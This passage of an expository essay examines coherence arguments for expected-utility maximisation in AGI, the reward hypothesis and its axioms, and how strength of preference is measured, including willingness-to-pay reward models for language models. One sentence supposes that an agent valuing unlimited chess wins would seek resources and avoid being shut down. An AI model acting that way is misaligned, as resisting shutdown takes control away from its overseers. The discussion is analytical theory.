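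Bales rejects all three. The first fails because there is no money pump for continuity. Bales also sees no good reason to expect AGI to avoid the near-pump, in which an agent pays a fixed price to remove an arbitrarily small risk. An AGI might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it. Such an AGI would not necessarily be easy to cheat. If someone promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would still have to consider whether the person was lying and whether there was a better use for the money. Bales is more sympathetic to keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. Another option is to drop the axiom, but we might learn little from the resulting model about what AGI will do.

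The argument for the second premise is that people will work hard to make AGI competent and will keep only the most capable systems, and that AI systems will help improve their successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove them. Bales agrees that there will be some such pressure but doubts that it will remove exploitable preferences completely.

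One of his reasons is that the benefits are smaller than they look. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone discovers it, wants to take advantage of it and is able to. For example, if an AGI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, nobody can exploit them without access to the mineral. (Ordinary events could also lead the agent through a losing series of choices, but Bales thinks this justifies only a limited immunity.) Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from threats, from people who know more about the stock market, or from lies, such as a seller passing off a forged manuscript as real.

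Removing every exploitable preference also takes effort that could go into making the system better at something else, such as reasoning about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable with a sufficiently detailed model of the world, although an agent may be able to approximate it. And an AGI that designs its own successor may not want to remove exploitable preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the cycle must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which its designer will regard as paying for a worse outcome.

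Bales also offers some evidence that he doesn't consider decisive. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, if Alice ranks three plans X > Y > Z, Bob ranks them Y > Z > X, and Carol ranks them Z > X > Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Researchers have also observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because humans have more complicated preferences.

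Company boards show that an exploitable procedure can survive when it is hard to exploit in practice. I am less sure that we can learn much about AI agents from this. A board makes a limited number of decisions, and a rival can't practise on a copy of it. Someone with a copy of an AI agent could try thousands of sequences of offers until one worked, then use it on the original. Bales leaves this question open but mentions that access to an AGI's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

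He still accepts a weaker prediction, that AGI will probably be closer to an expected-utility maximiser than it would have been without these pressures, especially in situations that it often encounters or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is compatible with the idea in Yudkowsky's 2015 essay that an advanced AI might look coherent to humans because we can't find its remaining flaws.

There is little direct evidence. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to measure whether a system pursues goals by training classifiers to distinguish behaviour that was nearly optimal for some reward function from random behaviour in small artificial environments, but they did not test whether the systems could be exploited. *Utility Engineering* found that language models' preferences became more coherent with scale, which is what the exploitation argument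 would lead us to expect and counts against the idea that more intelligent systems are generally less coherent. But the models were answering questions about which outcomes they preferred, and they might have become more consistent for reasons unrelated to exploitation. A better test would offer agents series of trades that would leave them worse off, at different stages of training, and check whether they accept fewer of them as they become more capable.

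### What the prediction rules out

Bales's objection to the third premise is that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It looks like the victim of a money pump, but it may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. If so, it got what it wanted each time and its preferences contain no cycle.

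Gustafsson blocks this move by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent is allowed to care about the difference. That is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but an AI system might care about the difference anyway. Bales thinks that predicting how AGI will behave requires independent evidence about which utility functions it is likely to have, for instance from studying current training methods. If we knew that a system valued each chess game it won equally, with no limit on when, where or how many, we could predict that it would probably try to gain resources and avoid being shut down. But that prediction depends mostly on what we assumed about its goal. Bales therefore recommends using expected utility as one model of AGI among several.

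The argument also does little to determine the sizes of an agent's utilities. The cautious traveller's utilities would protect an agent from sure losses just as well as the bolder traveller's, so a designer who wanted only that protection could use either.

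## Utility as a sum of rewards over time

An agent that acts repeatedly can reveal how large its differences in utility are relative to each other, even when nothing is uncertain. If it accepts a worse Monday in return for a better Tuesday, it values Tuesday's gain more than Monday's loss. Economists used such trades to derive cardinal utility without lotteries. Reinforcement learning researchers later combined this idea with the vNM axioms to determine which goals an agent can pursue by maximizing a sum of rewards.

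### Trading one day against another

In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, the economist Gerard Debreu (1959) studied cardinal utility in three situations. Two involve chance. In the third, the options have what Debreu calls independent factors, such as the goods in a basket or the events of different days.

Independence here means that an agent's ranking of what happens on some days does not depend on what happens on the others, as long as the others are the same either way. Someone who would rather walk on Monday and see a film on Tuesday than do the reverse must have this preference whether Wednesday is a holiday or a working day. If this holds for every group of days, at least three of the days matter, and preferences have no sudden jumps, the agent ranks whole plans by a sum:

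U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Suppose a worker with one free hour on Monday would just be willing to give it up for a better dinner on Tuesday. If she had three free hours, she would just be willing to give up two for the same dinner. Going from no free hours to one must then add as much utility as going from one to three, because each change is worth exactly one better dinner. If the better dinner adds 1, then zero, one and three free hours have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and we can work this out without asking her to choose between gambles.

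Rewards are cardinal only as long as we add them. A shopper who scores baskets by multiplying loaves by bottles would rank them the same way by adding the logarithms of the two quantities, and we cannot tell from her purchases which formula is the real one. In Baccelli and Mongin's term, the rewards are relatively cardinal, here relative to addition over time rather than averaging over chances.

Each day can still have a different scale. Tjalling Koopmans, whom Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits with the first axiomatic treatment of discounted utility, linked the scales in 1960 with a condition called stationarity. If two plans start with the same day, then removing that day and moving everything else forward does not change which plan is better. Each day's scale must then be a copy of the previous day's, shrunk by the same factor γ every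 time:

U = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

Independence is a strong assumption. Someone who had fish on Monday may want something else on Tuesday, and the formula cannot represent this. Pitis also cites a 2002 review that found little empirical evidence that the formula describes how people choose.

Another obstacle to using Debreu's approach for artificial agents is that it requires the agent to compare every combination of a first day with a second day, even though some combinations are impossible. For example, a robot that is in the kitchen at one step cannot be upstairs at the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give this as the reason they needed stronger axioms in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Most of the economists' results also assumed that outcomes were certain.

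### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the assumptions that have shaped the field. Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, as John McCarthy held, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

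In one sense the hypothesis is trivially true of any agent that satisfies the vNM axioms. Such an agent has a utility for every history, so we can define the reward for a new step t, taken after history h, as the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

A designer who wants a robot to sweep a floor exactly once can assign a utility of 1 to histories with one sweep and 0 to all others. The first sweep then earns a reward of 1, the second −1, and any further sweep 0. The rewards in any history add up to its utility, but the robot, or whoever rewards it, has to remember how often it has swept. In general, this kind of reward requires a complete memory of the history, which may be more than a limited agent or observer can manage.

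The hypothesis is more interesting if the reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. The vNM axioms do not guarantee that such a reward exists.

### A fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues supply the missing condition as a fifth axiom. It requires that each possible step t have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, that scales the strength of preferences about what comes after it. If the agent prefers history A to history B by some amount, it must prefer "t, then A" to "t, then B" by γ(t) times that amount. The same γ(t) must work for every A and B.

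The axiom uses lotteries to compare differences, as described earlier. When γ(t) is 1, an even chance of "t, then A" or B must be as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A. The agent then does not mind which history the step t delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies the four vNM axioms and this one if and only if its utility function has the form

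u(empty history) = 0
u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with h, and the agent ranks lotteries by the average of u. The proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that contains only t. The difference in utility between h and the empty history is u(h). Putting t in front of both turns this difference into u(t·h) − r(t), and by the axiom this must equal γ(t)u(h).

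For example, a cleaning robot might go through a history of three steps:

| Step | Reward r | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the kitchen | −1 | 0.9 |
| Sweep | 4 | 0.5 |
| Return to the dock | 10 | 0.9 |

We can work backwards. Docking alone has a utility of 10, since nothing follows it. Sweeping and then docking has a utility of 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. The whole history has a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Working forwards gives the same total, −1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = −1 + 3.6 + 4.5 = 7.1.

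The factor of 0.5 for sweeping is a fact about the robot's preferences that we could test. The robot should be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 2/3 chance of sweeping and then docking, and otherwise nothing
- a 2/3 chance of only sweeping, and otherwise only docking

Both have an expected utility of 6. Bowling and colleagues turn tests like this into an algorithm that needs preferences only about histories of one or two steps. If one sweep has a utility of 4 and two in a row have a utility of 6, the second sweep adds 2, half as much as the first, so γ is 0.5.

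A factor of 0 makes the agent indifferent to everything after a step. A designer who wants the floor swept at least once can give sweeping a reward of 1 and a factor of 0, and every other step a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. Any history with a sweep then has a utility of 1, however many sweeps follow. But no rewards and factors can represent a preference for exactly one sweep. The first sweep would have to reverse the agent's preference for sweeping over not sweeping, and a factor that is positive or zero cannot reverse a preference.

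### The zero of the reward scale

We can add a constant to a vNM utility function without changing the agent's preferences, but we cannot add one to the agent's rewards. The theorem sets the utility of the empty history to 0, so only the unit of utility is arbitrary. A history whose only step has a reward of 0 is therefore exactly as good as the empty history.

The docking robot described earlier gets a total reward of 7 on a three-move trip and 4 on a six-move trip. Doubling every reward gives 14 and 8, so the shorter trip is still better. But adding 2 to the reward for every move gives 13 and 16, which makes the longer trip better. If all trips had the same length and there were no discounting, adding a constant would make no difference. We can also meaningfully say that one reward is twice as large as another, which is not true of utilities in general.

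The fifth axiom also restricts the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a courier robot's utility is the square root of the number of parcels it delivers. At the start, the robot is indifferent between delivering one parcel for sure and an even chance of delivering four or none. Once it has delivered a parcel, the same choice is between a total of two for sure and an even chance of five or one. The expected utilities are now about 1.41 and 1.62, so the robot prefers the gamble. This violates the axiom because an earlier step has changed how the robot ranks what follows.

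When outcomes are certain, however, this robot prefers more parcels to fewer, and a reward of 1 per parcel represents that preference. It could satisfy Debreu's conditions and the vNM axioms without maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Adding rewards over time and averaging over possible outcomes by probability are separate assumptions, and an agent that uses the same rewards for both must be risk-neutral about its total reward.

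### Why one discount factor is not enough

Most work in reinforcement learning uses the same discount factor for every step. Pitis gives an example of preferences that a fixed discount factor cannot represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0.

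Suppose the best plan is worth 80 starting from the middle path and 70 starting from the high path, and waiting one step before following it lowers its value by 10 in both cases. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for a step must be −3 on the high path, because −3 + 0.9 × 70 = 60, and −2 on the middle path, because −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. Repeating these rewards forever gives −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which are the wrong values in the wrong order. Pitis shows that no other fixed discount factor below 1 corrects the order.

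Using different discount factors for different paths gives the right values. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, staying there is worth 50, and waiting one step before following the best plan is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. For the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 give the right values.

A fixed factor is good enough if the agent only needs to find the best plan. For any fixed factor below 1, some rewards give the best plan its correct utility, as −3 and −2 do in the example. But these rewards can put the other plans in the wrong order. If an agent failed to find the best plan and used them to compare the two inferior paths, it would wrongly pick the middle one.

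Pitis derives a formula much like Bowling and colleagues' but allows a step's factor to exceed 1 as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Some economists had argued this is impossible, because repeating such a step forever would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate sequences that cannot happen, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening move forever.

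Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identify the conditions under which an agent's utility is a sum of rewards without discounting. They call an agent's preferences memoryless if it ranks its possible futures in the same way whatever led up to the present. Memorylessness implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it, but it does not imply a simple sum. Suppose one first step has a reward of 5 and a multiplier of 0.1, and another has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. Following the first with a future worth 10 gives 6, and following the second with a future worth 8 gives 9. The agent therefore prefers the option with both the smaller reward and the less valuable future, which would be impossible if utility were a simple sum.

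A stronger condition, additivity, rules this out by making every multiplier 1. A still stronger condition applies to goals such as winning at chess, where only the final position matters, but not to gymnastics, where the way one gets there matters too. Under this condition, the utility of a history is the score of its last state minus the score of its first. Adding a constant to every score leaves this difference unchanged, so the zero of the scores is again arbitrary.

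### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The task might be a set of acceptable policies (rules for what Bob does in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

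The counterexamples are of two types. In the first, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state that Bob never reaches. Both policies produce the same behaviour, so they earn the same rewards. In the second, Alice wants Bob to take different actions in two states, but does not mind which action he takes in which state.

Suppose Bob visits two rooms in turn and paints each one red or blue, and Alice wants the colours to differ. The total reward for red then blue plus the total for blue then red equals the total for red twice plus the total for blue twice, because both sums contain each room's reward for each colour once. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. A similar problem arises when Alice wants a robot on a grid always to move in the same direction, whichever it is.

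Bowling and colleagues classify the two types differently. They assume that preferences between policies derive from preferences between the histories that the policies produce, and the first type violates this assumption. The first type does not seem to be a serious objection to rewards, since Alice's preference concerns something that never happens.

The second type violates the fifth axiom. Alice prefers blue to red in the second room if the first was red, and red to blue if the first was blue. At least one of these first steps must therefore create or reverse a preference between the two second steps considered alone, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. Alice's goal is sensible, so this is a limitation of Markov rewards.

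Such cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

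The usual remedy is to give the agent more information. If Bob's observation in the second room includes the colour of the first, Alice can reward him for using the other colour. The courier robot's preferences would also fit the hypothesis if it could see how many parcels it had delivered. But with enough information added, each observation contains the whole history, and the hypothesis becomes trivially true again. Its practical content therefore depends on how much the agent has to remember.

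A designer could also specify goals in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one ranking of policies that temporal logic can express but Markov rewards cannot, and another for which the reverse is true, so neither method can completely replace the other.

### Whose goal the rewards express

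So far, the preferences have mostly belonged to the agent, which could in principle calculate its rewards from what it observes. In practice, they usually belong to a designer, who may see things the agent cannot. For example, she may see on a camera that a robot has broken a vase behind it. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the axioms to the designer's preferences over her own observations. She sends the agent rewards that she has already discounted, and the agent only adds them up. In the three-step example, the robot would receive −1, 3.6 and 4.5.

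In this version, the theorem shows that the rewards can represent the designer's preferences, but not that the agent shares them or that training will make it act on them. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a language the designer uses to express a task, not as the task itself. To use it, the designer may need to know a lot about the agent's environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

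Designers also use rewards to guide learning. A chess program might learn faster if it gets a small reward for each piece it captures, though its designer cares only about winning. The sum of these rewards is not the designer's utility function, and a program that maximised it might delay winning to capture more pieces.

### Discounting for convenience

In the theorem, both the rewards and the discount factor come from preferences. But Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. One advantage of a fixed factor below 1 is that it keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite.

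The choice of discount factor can change what an agent does. Suppose one machine pays 0.8 every time. A second machine has a 10% chance of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays nothing. A single try reveals which kind it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying with the first machine is worth 8 and trying the second one first is worth 7.48, so the agent never tries the second. With the same rewards and a factor of 0.99, the values are 80 and 81.28, so the agent should try it.

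Tannira and Bettencourt prefer to derive discounting from its causes, such as the risk that an agent will not survive to collect a reward. A discount factor of 0.99 then means a 1% chance at each step that the interaction will end. This gives the designer something to measure, but it does not always lead to a fixed factor. If the designer thinks the chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the average chance is 0.7 for surviving one step and 0.53 for surviving two. The second step reduces the chance by a smaller proportion than the first, because an agent that has survived one step is more likely to be in the safer environment.

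Small errors in the discount factor also matter when it is close to 1. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%. A designer who carefully derives every reward from her preferences but picks a standard discount factor could therefore end up with an agent that doesn't make the trade-offs over time that she wanted.

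## Utility as strength of preference and as choice frequency

A traveller who strongly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, but only slightly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, has compared two differences in utility without considering a gamble or a plan for several days. Some researchers based cardinal utility on such comparisons. Others inferred the differences from how often people choose one option over another, a method developers now use to train language models.

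### Comparing improvements

Pareto remarked in 1909 that a consumer may know whether one change would satisfy him more than another, but thought such judgements too imprecise for science. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange tried to derive cardinal utility from such comparisons. His proof was faulty, but in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt found axioms that worked.

Alt's basic notion is a relation among four options. Write wx ≿ yz if an agent prefers w to x at least as much as it prefers y to z. If these comparisons satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function u such that

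wx ≿ yz if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z),

and any other function that fits this formula is a positive affine transformation of u. Economists call the formula a difference representation.

We can find the numbers by setting Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, then finding a city that is preferred to Amsterdam as strongly as Cardiff is preferred to it. If that city is Athens, its utility is 0.5. If Bangkok is halfway between Athens and Cardiff in the same sense, its utility is 0.75. For the cautious traveller described earlier, who liked Bangkok exactly halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff, this method would give Bangkok a utility of 0.5, whereas her choices among lotteries gave it 0.75.

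The method needs options that lie halfway between others in preference. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, points out that the usual axioms require infinitely many options unless the options are equally spaced in preference. An agent choosing among six holidays has too few options, and they are unlikely to be equally spaced.

Strengths of preference must also add up. Suppose a parent ranks four schools A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and prefers A to B by more than she prefers C to D. She must then prefer A to C by more than she prefers B to D, because both of these gaps include the gap between B and C. If she says the opposite, no utility function fits her comparisons. Samuelson complained in 1938 that there was no reason why people should obey this restriction. Gerasimou agrees and considers the opposite answer perfectly reasonable. He proposes giving each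 *pair* of schools a number, and requires only that the gap between A and C be at least as large as each of the two gaps inside it. Those numbers are ordinal, so deriving cardinal utility depends mostly on the assumption that gaps add up.

Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, replies that the restriction is less arbitrary than it looks. A ranking of the schools already implies that the gap between A and D is at least as large as the gap between B and C, since every increasing transformation of the utilities preserves this. The ranking leaves other comparisons undecided, such as A to B against C to D, but those it does decide obey Samuelson's restriction. Baccelli concludes that the only distinctively cardinal assumption is completeness, the ability to compare every gap with every other. This is a fair point about rankings, but the parent can rank the schools in the ordinary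 way and still answer the undecided comparisons inconsistently.

### Three tenets of ordinalism

Many economists rejected preference differences because they thought nobody could observe them. Baccelli and Mongin divide the ordinalist position into three claims:

1. Utility functions only represent preferences.
2. Preferences only rank options.
3. Choices reveal only how preferences rank options.

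The first two claims together imply that utility is ordinal but, as noted earlier, the first does not imply it alone.

Lange and his followers rejected the second claim but kept the third. They thought people could compare improvements, but only by introspection. Roy Allen wrote in 1935 that no act of choice could express such a comparison. If he was right, the approach would be awkward to apply to an artificial agent, whose reports about itself might have little connection to how it chooses. The philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected both claims. He did not object to introspection, but thought choices could provide more secure evidence.

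### Money, work and swaps

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, describe three ways to observe preference differences in choices, one of which uses money. Suppose Jones owns a bicycle and a radio and would like a better one of each. If he would pay at least as much to upgrade the bicycle as to upgrade the radio, the difference in utility between the two bicycles is at least as great as that between the two radios.

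Suppes and Winet assume that a person would always pay more for a larger difference in utility, but not that utility is proportional to money. If Jones would pay $100 for the bicycle upgrade and $50 for the radio upgrade, they conclude only that the bicycle upgrade is the larger improvement, not that it is twice as large. Finding the ratio requires further comparisons.

Another method replaces money with work and measures how many hours Jones would work for each upgrade. Both methods use something outside the original options. Baccelli and Mongin note that the agent must therefore rank amounts of money or work the same way whichever goods it has, and that some amount must exactly balance each upgrade.

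The remaining method uses only the options themselves. Suppes and Winet imagine giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer. She can exchange the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender. If she exchanges the toaster, then

u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) ≥ u(blender) − u(waxer).

After enough offers of this kind, an observer could compare any two differences in utility. For example, if the toaster, waxer, blender and waffle iron have utilities of 2, 3, 5 and 6, exchanging the toaster for the waffle iron gains her 4, and exchanging the waxer for the blender gains her 2.

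The housewife is choosing between two pairs of appliances, a waffle iron with a waxer or a toaster with a blender. Her choice reveals the differences in value only if the value of each appliance does not depend on what else she owns. If she wanted the blender mainly to make waffle batter, it would be worth less to her without the waffle iron, and the value of a pair would not be the sum of the values of its appliances. The same independence lets an agent's utility be a sum over different days. Suppes and Winet point out that the experiment would test for this independence, because violations would show up as inconsistent exchanges.

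Some offers are a choice between two changes for the worse, neither of which anyone would accept voluntarily. An experimenter could insist that the housewife make one of the exchanges. Baccelli and Mongin think this is no more artificial than the experiments on lotteries that economists already accept. An observer can also avoid the problem by reversing the changes. If going from the waffle iron back to the toaster is a bigger loss than going from the blender back to the waxer, then going from the toaster to the waffle iron must be a bigger gain than going from the waxer to the blender, and she can choose freely between those gains.

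Baccelli and Mongin ask whether each proposed source of cardinal utility rests on genuine choices and whether its axioms are about strength of preference. Choices among gambles meet the first criterion but not the second, because the vNM axioms concern risk. Swaps meet both, so Baccelli and Mongin find them the most defensible basis for a cardinal utility that represents only preferences. But the case for swaps is mostly theoretical. Suppes never ran the swapping experiment, and in 1965 he and Luce knew of no experiments that had tried to measure utility differences by such methods.

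Even this utility is only relatively cardinal. Suppose four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. We could instead give them utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and compare ratios rather than differences. The three steps would still be equal, since each doubles the utility, and every comparison of two improvements would come out the same. Baccelli and Mongin accept this. They claim that utility can represent strength of preference in either format.

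### Just noticeable differences

Another possible way to measure strength of preference is to count Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increases in pleasure, which psychologists call just noticeable differences. Suppose an employee is indifferent between two salaries unless one is more than 10% higher. Starting from $20,000, the successive thresholds are $22,000, $24,200 and so on. There are seven full steps from $20,000 to $40,000, but only four from $40,000 to $60,000. If every step adds the same utility, the first $20,000 rise is worth more to her than the second.

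Her choices reveal the steps because her indifference is not transitive. She is indifferent between $20,000 and $21,000, and between $21,000 and $22,500, but she prefers $22,500 to $20,000. The evidence for a cardinal scale comes from her violating a vNM axiom. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) argues that economists dismiss utility as merely ordinal because they assume that indifference is transitive, and that just noticeable differences make the utility function "almost unique". The function is not quite unique because the steps do not determine how utility rises within each step.

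The weak point is the assumption that every step matters equally, which is hard to believe for a machine. A robot with a more precise thermometer can distinguish more temperatures, but its designer does not necessarily care more about whether the room is warm.

### Paying for better answers

The money method now has an application in AI. As mentioned earlier, Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the developer's preferred language model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons of responses are identical, any algorithm that uses only these comparisons must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

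Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. Five labellers provided more than 25,000 such judgements about conversations from two public collections. In some cases the labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a sum. Whitfill and Slocum reported that valuing each improvement took only 6–10% longer than picking a response.

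The figures seem sensible. One labeller gave 6.34 to the improvement from a spreadsheet error message to a proper answer about common data structures. A slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" scored 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum fit a score r to the responses so that r(better) − r(worse) is as close as possible to what people would pay. They prove that with enough data, maximising the average score gives the developer's most preferred model. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences over models satisfy the vNM axioms, so the averaging is still justified by those axioms rather than by strength of preference. It also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1. Suppes and Winet's method did not need this assumption.

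In the most direct of their three experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to tune a language model on comparisons. The two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each as a whole. Their method favoured the model people preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, their method favoured the preferred model in 92% and DPO in 33%.

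In the next experiment, an existing scoring model replaced the human labellers. Training on the sizes of its preferences gave an average score 50% higher than training on its comparisons, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.

The last experiment used the real judgements to tune a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | With willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
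| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as another AI model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a test of chat quality | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Overall, the new method was no better at favouring the preferred response, and neither method did much better than chance. The new method did better on the responses that mattered more and worse on style, which is the trade-off a developer would want. The two methods performed about equally on standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness. These results support the claim that sizes contain useful information, but the clearest gains came from small or simulated problems.

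To put the labellers' figures in a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum also divided each person's figures by their standard deviation, so that someone who named large sums for everything would not dominate. Dividing a single labeller's utility function by a constant changes nothing, which is their justification for this step, but dividing two labellers' figures by different constants changes how much each labeller counts. If one had mostly seen corrections of medical errors and the other mostly corrections of spelling, the two kinds of correction would come out looking about equally important.

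### From choice rates to utilities

Most developers infer how much better a response is from how often people choose it, instead of asking them directly. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers noticed that people comparing two weights or two sounds give inconsistent answers when the two are nearly the same, and more consistent answers as the difference grows.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that the value a person sees in an option varies from moment to moment around a fixed average, following a bell curve. The person picks whichever option seems better at the time. If u(x) and u(y) are the averages, the probability of choosing x over y is

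P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two momentary values, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If σ is 1, a gap of 1 in utility means that the person chooses x 84% of the time.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a slightly different curve in 1952:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

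In their model, a utility gap of 0 gives a choice rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so an option chosen three times out of four has a utility gap of log 3, or about 1.1, over the alternative.

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change these choice rates, but doubling every utility does. The curve therefore fixes the unit of utility, which depends on how erratically the agent chooses. Suppose two people care equally about getting the better of two answers, but one reads carefully and chooses it 88% of the time, while the other is tired and chooses it 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assigns them utility gaps of 2 and 0.5, as if the first person cared four times as much.

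Debreu showed in 1958 that, under certain conditions, choice rates have a difference representation without assuming a particular curve. The main condition is Samuelson's restriction applied to frequencies: if a is chosen over b at least as often as d is chosen over e, and b is chosen over c at least as often as e is chosen over f, then a is chosen over c at least as often as d is chosen over f.

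### Reward models

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. The training procedure adjusts the scores to make people's choices between responses as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of

−log P(chosen over rejected).

If the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, this penalty is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13, so the procedure will change the scores more.

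The penalty depends only on the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change it. But the developer then trains the language model to maximise its average score over all prompts, so the relative sizes of the gaps on different prompts matter too.

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice rates give the wrong sizes for differences in utility. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The choice rates are about the same, so the formula treats the two improvements as about equally large. Gerasimou describes a more extreme version of the problem, which goes back to 1959. Anyone would choose either $5 or $5,000 over nothing every time, so the model cannot distinguish $5 from $5,000.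 Theorists avoid this by assuming that no choice is ever certain.

Datasets also rarely contain more than one comparison of the same pair of responses. One choice isn't enough to estimate a frequency, so a reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. If responses with spelling mistakes lose 95% of the time, the model can learn to subtract about 3 points for a mistake. Generalising makes it possible to estimate the frequency, but the penalty doesn't measure how much the mistake matters.

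Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that the two kinds of measurement differ in practice. A model they trained on willingness to pay predicted new willingness-to-pay figures with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. This suggests that choice rates miss much of what people report, although we would expect a model to better predict the kind of data it was trained on.

### Pooling many people's choices

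Thurstone's formula described the inconsistent choices of one person. A reward model usually learns from many people, who may each be consistent but disagree. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a short answer and 40 people strongly prefer a detailed one. The short answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the formula gives it a lead of 0.41. It would have the same lead if the 60 people felt strongly and the 40 hardly cared. If the short answer is worth 1 unit to each person who prefers it and the detailed one is worth 10 units to each of the others, the short answer scores higher even though its total benefit is 60 units and the detailed answer's is 400.

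In this case the score measures how popular an answer is. A developer who treats it as strength of preference assumes that opinions divide more evenly when people care less, which is often false. People disagree about abortion, for example, even though many of them feel strongly about it.

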